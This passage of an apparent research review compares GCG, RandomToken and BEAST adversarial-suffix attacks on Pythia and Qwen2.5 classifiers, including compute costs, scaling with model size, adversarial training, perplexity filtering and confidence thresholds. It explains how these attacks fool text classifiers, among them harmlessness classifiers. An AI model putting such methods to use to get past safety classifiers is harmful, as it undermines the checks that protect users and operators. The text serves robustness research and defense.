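The white-box attacker uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which also appends ten tokens but improves them in rounds. Each round, GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements for single tokens, tests a sample of them on the model, and keeps the best.

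BEAST is a beam search that doesn't use gradients. It builds a 25-token string one token at a time. At each step, a small language model proposes seven next tokens for each partial string, and the attacker keeps the seven resulting strings that bring the classifier closest to the wrong answer. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its parameters.

Howe and colleagues designed RandomToken to resemble GCG without the gradient, so the pair is a close modern counterpart of Key\* and HotFlip. The match isn't exact because RandomToken starts again each round, whereas GCG keeps its progress and even Key\* kept the best edit it had found.

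### Comparing the attacks at equal compute

Comparing GCG and RandomToken after the same number of rounds would unfairly favor GCG, because each GCG round takes far more compute. A RandomToken try takes one forward pass. In Howe and colleagues' settings, a GCG round takes 128 forward passes to test candidates, plus one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient. They count a backward pass as two forward passes, so a GCG round takes as much compute as 131 RandomToken tries.

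The same arithmetic shows roughly how much compute each attack uses against the classifiers that were not trained to resist attacks. The estimate for BEAST excludes the small model that proposes its tokens.

| Attack | Setting | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | 1,280 tries | 1,280 |
| BEAST | 25 steps, 49 candidates each | 1,225 |
| GCG on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch | 10 rounds | 1,310 |
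| GCG on Helpful, Harmless and WordLength | 2 rounds | 262 |

The three attackers had almost equal compute on the first three tasks, but RandomToken had nearly five times as much as GCG on the other three.

Howe and colleagues describe GCG as stronger than the other two attacks. They plot each attack's results separately and don't state how large GCG's lead is at equal compute.

There is good reason to expect gradient access to help, because it narrows the search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of Pythia's, ten positions allow about 500,000 single-token replacements. Testing them all would take as much compute as 3,800 rounds of GCG. The gradient reduces them to 256 per position, or 2,560 in total. Computing it takes about 2% of the compute in each round.

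GCG's lead over RandomToken reflects more than the value of the gradient. A fairer test would compare GCG with an attacker that draws its 128 candidates at random in each round, measures their effect and keeps the best. That attacker would use almost the same amount of compute as GCG and differ only in how it chooses candidates. BEAST is closer to this than RandomToken because it also builds on earlier steps. But it appends more tokens, can't revise those it has already placed, and tries only the continuations that the small model proposes.

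The two gradient-free attacks also need over 1,200 queries per text, more than the limits of 300 and 1,000 in the earlier hard-label studies. BEAST can't run on a service that returns only a label. If the classifier is a language model, an attacker can try asking it for a confidence score. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) presents a word-swapping attack that uses the confidence the model states in words to judge which swaps are working. This signal may be weak, since Obadinma and Zhu found that models state high confidence whatever the input, unless the prompt explicitly tells them to do otherwise.

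### Larger models are not reliably harder to fool

GCG succeeded on almost 100% of film reviews against the smallest Pythia classifier and on under 20% against the largest. On spam, however, its success rate was higher against a Pythia classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, classifier size made no visible difference.

Size mattered less for Qwen2.5, partly because the largest Qwen2.5 classifier was only 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's much larger training dataset also contributed. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers resisted GCG somewhat better on film reviews and on Harmless, but not on spam, and the results on Helpful were unclear. The results for RandomToken and BEAST were similarly mixed.

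Success rates on different tasks are hard to compare because the classifiers differ so much in accuracy before the attack. On Helpful, even the largest Pythia classifier was right only about 61% of the time. A model that does little better than guessing probably has low confidence in many of its correct answers, so a small change to the text may be enough to flip them. This may be why two rounds of GCG were enough to produce useful results on that task, while film reviews and spam took ten.

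Each attempt against a larger model takes more compute, because the compute for a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. An attempt against the largest Pythia classifier takes about 1,500 times as much compute as one against the smallest. To separate this increase from resistance to the attack, Howe and colleagues divided the compute for each attack by the compute for the model's original training. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the number of parameters cancels out of this ratio. For a 200-token email, ten rounds of GCG take about three ten-millionths of the original training compute at any model size.

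Measured this way, success rose smoothly with compute. The researchers fitted the results with the formula

odds of success = 10ᵇ × (compute)ᵃ

where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model, task and attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of texts, which is odds of 0.25. If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds to 0.5, a success rate of 33%. If a is 0.5, doubling the compute raises the success rate only to 26%.

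The exponent a was usually smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped attackers less against them. Exceptions included BEAST against Pythia on spam and RandomToken on WordLength, where attackers gained more from extra compute as the models grew.

### Adversarial training works better, within limits

In the HotFlip experiment, the 2018 classifier was still open to attack on 69% of articles after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues got much lower rates with GCG. In each round of training, they altered 200 more texts to attack the current classifier, then trained it on a mixture of altered and unaltered texts. They also made the attack stronger as training went on.

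Five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Further training brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. In spam classification, an attack using one-millionth of the compute of Pythia's original training succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original training compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

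The protection also worked against BEAST and against a GCG attack with twice as many rounds, but it depended heavily on where the attacker added tokens. With the tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance on spam, while the smaller ones kept less. No model resisted reliably when the tokens came at the beginning. The classifiers had apparently learned to discount odd text near the end, which is easier than learning to cope with misspellings anywhere in an article.

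Training on random tokens gave much weaker protection against GCG. GCG's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and the larger models benefited less. This resembles the 2018 result, where training on Key\* examples hardly reduced HotFlip's success. Howe and colleagues suggest that small models benefit just from learning that strange endings exist, whereas large models need harder examples.

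Filtering out unusually worded text is only a partial defense. The researchers measured the perplexity, which rises when wording is unusual, of 21 texts altered by BEAST. The highest value within the text rose in only two of the 21, and the average rose in nine. Perplexity varied so much among ordinary texts that any cutoff would either miss many attacks or flag many normal texts.

At any given model size, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse if the trend continues. They adversarially trained Pythia classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with up to 7 billion, so the trend may not hold for much larger models.

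### Confident errors on newer classifiers

Howe and colleagues' success rates all count any misclassification as a success, regardless of the classifier's confidence. A confidence threshold would probably widen the gap between GCG and RandomToken. If one random string in 1,000 changed the label, RandomToken would succeed 72% of the time with 1,280 tries. If only one in ten of those label-changing strings also raised the wrong class's probability above 0.9, its success rate at that threshold would be 12%. RandomToken can't build on a string that raises this probability to 0.6, whereas GCG can keep increasing it by lowering the loss on the wrong class, even after the label changes.

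No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared gradient-guided and gradient-free attacks on a large-language-model classifier using the same confidence threshold. Two studies from 2026 apply thresholds to such classifiers, but only with black-box attacks.

*JevAdvBench* tested twelve attack methods on the decision model Jev, ranging from typos and synonyms to false arguments and planted commands. Language models reviewed the altered texts and removed those whose correct answer had changed. False arguments made 77.2% of Jev's correct answers wrong, compared with 24.1% for typos and 9.1% for synonyms. A successful typo attack took a median of 578 queries. When reused against eight open models, the typos found by attacking Jev succeeded on between 6.7% and 12.7% of correct answers.

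The researchers then counted only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. The table pools the results of all twelve methods. The researchers ran the search only on Jev and tested the other models on the texts it found.

| Model | Any wrong answer | Answers still at 0.8 or above | Share of those that were wrong | Confident errors among all attacked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 46.3% | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
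| Decider-4B | 51.0% | 78.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| Open-Jev-9B | 45.5% | 72.2% | 28.5% | 20.6% |
| Kev-4B | 41.7% | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

Kev-4B and Open-Jev-9B gave wrong answers at similar rates, but Open-Jev-9B made eight times as many confident errors. Much of this gap could come from how the two models scale their confidence, as with the sharpened and flattened versions of DeBERTa. The first column also can't be compared exactly with the last, because the first includes yes-or-no questions, while the threshold test covers only multiple-choice and rating questions that the model had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8.

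With Jev's threshold raised to 0.99, 37.7% of the attacked answers were still above it, and 7.9% of those were wrong. Wrong answers above the threshold fell from 13.8% to 3% of all attacked answers, but the system would have to send almost two-thirds of the attacked answers to a person. The search stopped soon after an answer became wrong and didn't try to reach a confidence of 0.8 or 0.99, so an attacker who did could probably cause more errors above those thresholds.

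The other study, *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested three language-model classifiers on AG's News. When added text caused wrong answers, a confidence threshold set on unaltered articles let through at least half of those answers.
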